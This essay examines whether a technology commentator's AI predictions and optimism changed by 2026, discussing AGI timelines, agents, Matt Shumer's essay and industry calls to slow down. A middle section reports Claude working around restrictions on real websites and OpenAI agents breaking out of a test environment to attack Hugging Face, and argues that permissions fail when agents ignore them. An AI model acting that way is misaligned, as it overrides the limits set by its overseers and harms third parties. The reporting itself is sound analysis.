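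Wolfe added that maybe he was being pessimistic. That word suggests he was looking forward to AGI, since someone who feared it would call a late arrival optimistic. His three years end in October 2027, though even then people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

He was also cautious about agents. He didn't expect a single agent to suit everybody in the very near term, because people want different things from an agent, and an airline pilot's ideal agent would be of little use to a YouTuber. He predicted "a whole bunch of little sparks of agents", each doing a different job, and thought a personal assistant that could do anything was "still a little ways off". Lands appears to be the one who guessed five years.

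Wolfe had already built a small automated system for email. He puts a message in a particular Gmail folder, and the automation service Make.com detects it. An AI model then reads the message and picks a reply from a handful he wrote in advance.

In the same episode, the hosts disagreed about how AI would improve. OpenAI's new o1 model spent longer working on a problem before it answered, and Lands expected much of AI's future progress to come from this method. Wolfe thought it was useful for hard mathematics and code but doubted that most people would want to wait. He said nobody wants an AI to spend fifteen minutes finding the best ice cream shop nearby. He was probably right about such searches, but mathematics and code turned out to matter a great deal. By 2026, models could finish programming tasks that would take a professional a full day.

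The blogging agent he described to Fier in January 2025 was more ambitious than one that sorts email, but it was still a specialised agent of the kind he had predicted. The same month, in *AI Predictions That Will Completely Change Life In 2025*, Wolfe and Lands (2025) discussed OpenAI's forthcoming o3 model and its possible effects on jobs. The episode's description doesn't separate the two hosts' predictions or give a new date for AGI.

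Dylan Curious also reports, in an undated summary, that Wolfe thought AI would probably be able to make Hollywood-quality films by 2030, but that many people would object and might still prefer films made by humans. Wolfe was less definite about home supercomputers that could run large AI systems, telling listeners of The Next Wave that most people might have one in three years, or ten, or twenty. These forecasts are so loose that he could change his mind by several years without contradicting them.

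### "Something Big Is Happening"

If Wolfe's view changed, the most likely sign is a YouTube video from February 2026 in which he discussed Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening". The essay had drawn more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's article on it. Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant, so he has a commercial interest in persuading people to use AI. Shumer compared the present to February 2020, when most people had not yet understood what Covid would do to their lives.

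Shumer's main claim about work is that AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work". Elezea's *An AI Wake-Up Call* quotes his argument that people displaced by earlier inventions could move into other work. A factory worker could retrain for an office job, and a shop assistant could move into logistics. He writes that AI, however, is improving at whatever the displaced worker might retrain for.

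Shumer's view directly contradicts Wolfe's October 2024 argument that people always find new ways to be useful. If Wolfe agreed with Shumer, he would have to give up that argument or explain why AI will still leave a gap for people to fill. A statement from him on this point would be much better evidence that his view had changed than general excitement about new models.

Shumer's other large claim is that AI now helps to build its successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate. The business podcast Ctrl AI Profit lists this among the essay's main points, together with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete by itself. That length had been doubling every four to seven months. In a year, it would grow from one hour to eight at the faster rate, or to a little over three at the slower rate.

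But writing code is only part of building a model. Developers also need computing power, and people have to choose the experiments and check the results. Demirer and colleagues found that extra AI output is a poor replacement for missing human work, at least in ordinary software. The same could be true of AI research, in which case people would limit the speed of the loop until AI could do their part too.

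Shumer's critics accepted some of his facts but disputed his conclusions. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* (2026) recommends the essay but warns readers against its conclusions. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, expected a much narrower disruption, limited to programming and a few other technical areas. The blogger ɖʀɛǟ (2026), in *Maybe we are not doomed by AI*, agreed with Newport and compared AI to Google's search engine, which made people faster at their jobs without replacing them.

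Newport's limit already looks too tight, because AI is a plausible cause of the decline in call centre jobs. But that decline is still small, far short of the general replacement that Shumer described. The disagreement may be partly about timing, since an AI model can become good at a job years before employers reorganise the work around it.

It is hard to tell which side Wolfe took. A blogger's partly Gemini-written summary of *The AI Wake-Up Call Everyone Needs Right Now!* mixes Shumer's claims with whatever Wolfe added. According to the summary, the newest models show "genuine judgment and taste", which is almost exactly what Shumer wrote. The "host" recommends paying for better models and spending at least an hour a day using them on difficult problems. But Shumer gives similar advice and told CNBC that people in the workforce should start using and experimenting with AI, so Wolfe may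 only have been passing on Shumer's advice.

The video shows that Wolfe thought the essay was important enough to tell his audience about. It doesn't show that he now expected AGI before October 2027 or had stopped believing people would find new work, since he could explain the argument at length without agreeing with all of it.

### Whether "tool" still fits an agent

Wolfe's email helper is easy to call a tool because he chooses which messages it handles and writes every reply it can send. The worst it can do is pick the wrong reply. Agents that can browse the web, write programs and choose their own methods are harder to describe as tools, because an agent, as Wolfe defines it, uses tools itself, as a worker does.

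Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the comparison strained for another reason. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) imagined a hammer coming off the production line and announcing, "I am a hammer, how interesting!" to illustrate that larger AI systems increasingly seem to be aware of what they are. Whether they really are aware is a separate problem, and Dylan Curious reports that Wolfe sees a similar difficulty in telling whether an AI's emotions are genuine. But an agent can do something its user never wanted without being aware of anything.

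In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use, including some sites that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

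A defender of the word "tool" could reply that people were still in charge, since Anthropic's staff set the tasks, gave Claude access to the internet, and removed that access when they disliked the results. On this view, Claude resembles a badly adjusted machine, and its owner should set tighter limits. The reply is right about responsibility, because blaming Claude doesn't excuse the company that connected it to the internet.

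The reply is weaker as an account of control. Permissions protect people only if the agent keeps to them, and the behaviour that worried Anthropic was working around restrictions. An employer also sets an employee's tasks and limits their access, but we don't usually call the employee a tool. Employers supervise staff because staff choose their own methods and sometimes choose badly.

Taking away access also works only after somebody notices the problem. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) describes a more serious case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI had set its agents' task and the boundary of their secure test environment, but over several months the agents worked together to break out and then attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

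These cases came from AI companies' tests and internal work, and an ordinary user who asks Claude for video titles faces nothing like them. The word "tool" still fits that use well, but it becomes misleading when the AI chooses its own steps and can affect people who never agreed to use it. Wolfe's optimism depends on users getting more of what they want, so agents that ignore limits are a practical problem for his case, even leaving aside extinction. A small business that gives an agent its customers' data needs to know what the agent will do when it meets an obstacle.

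### Danger and advice in 2026

By September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were talking about AI's dangers in a way that would have surprised people two years earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models, and warned that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand and control it. He also thought that existing models were already misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe and lacked only the capability. Millar reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

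Days earlier, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) had quoted similar views from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs agreed on shared safety standards.

These calls bear directly on Wolfe's October 2024 comparison of AI to a train that would run over anyone who tried to stop it, because some of the people building AI now wanted to slow down. His answer would show whether he still thought resistance was futile, or had only ever meant that one person can't stop AI alone.

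There is no known statement from Wolfe on whether his view changed as AI became more capable. His newsletter archive for autumn 2026 lists an issue called "AI safety alarm bells" on 16 October. Of the nine headlines from then to 13 November, it is the only one that mentions safety. Others include "3 Claude features to know" and "OpenAI hits $1.25T". The headline shows that his newsletter covered the subject, but not whether he thought the alarm was justified.

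Earlier episodes of his podcast, The Next Wave, don't show whether his view changed either. The notes to *How Microsoft is Fixing the Biggest AI Agent Problem*, from September 2025, begin with AI alignment and safety, and in early 2026 the show covered Moltbook and the Pentagon dispute. These episodes are weak evidence of growing concern, because the hosts had already devoted an episode to SB 1047 in July 2024 and news programmes cover whatever is current. Wolfe also gave no estimate of the danger in 2024 to compare with a later one.

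His silence about the calls to slow down is also weak evidence. State of AI's *Adjacent Voice*, an unsigned profile that looks for subjects a business commentator could cover better than Wolfe, lists governance and workforce effects among the subjects he omits. That is an exaggeration, given the SB 1047 episode and his remarks to Fier about jobs, but he does put most of his effort into other subjects. The podcast, where he has more room for such subjects as governance and jobs, had also slowed down. Play Podcasts counted 51 episodes in 2025, but by mid-May 2026 the newest was about two months old.

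There is better evidence about his advice. In October 2024 he told people to learn AI and build it into their work, and in January 2025 he urged them to start a newsletter or sell a small program. In late November 2026, *Keep up with AI in five minutes, twice a week* offered news and tools to "creators, builders, and anyone trying to stay ahead of the curve", and gave new subscribers a free database of more than 38 ways to earn side income with AI. It makes the same offer as before, though it is a sales page and he may give more cautious advice elsewhere.

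Wolfe could have kept this advice while changing his mind about nearly everything else. Shumer expects AI to improve at almost any mental work and tells people to practise with it. ɖʀɛǟ expects AI to turn out more like Google, but thinks that people who adopt new technology do better than those who refuse. If AI does turn out like Google, learning it early could help someone for a whole career. If Shumer is right, the advantage may last only a few years.
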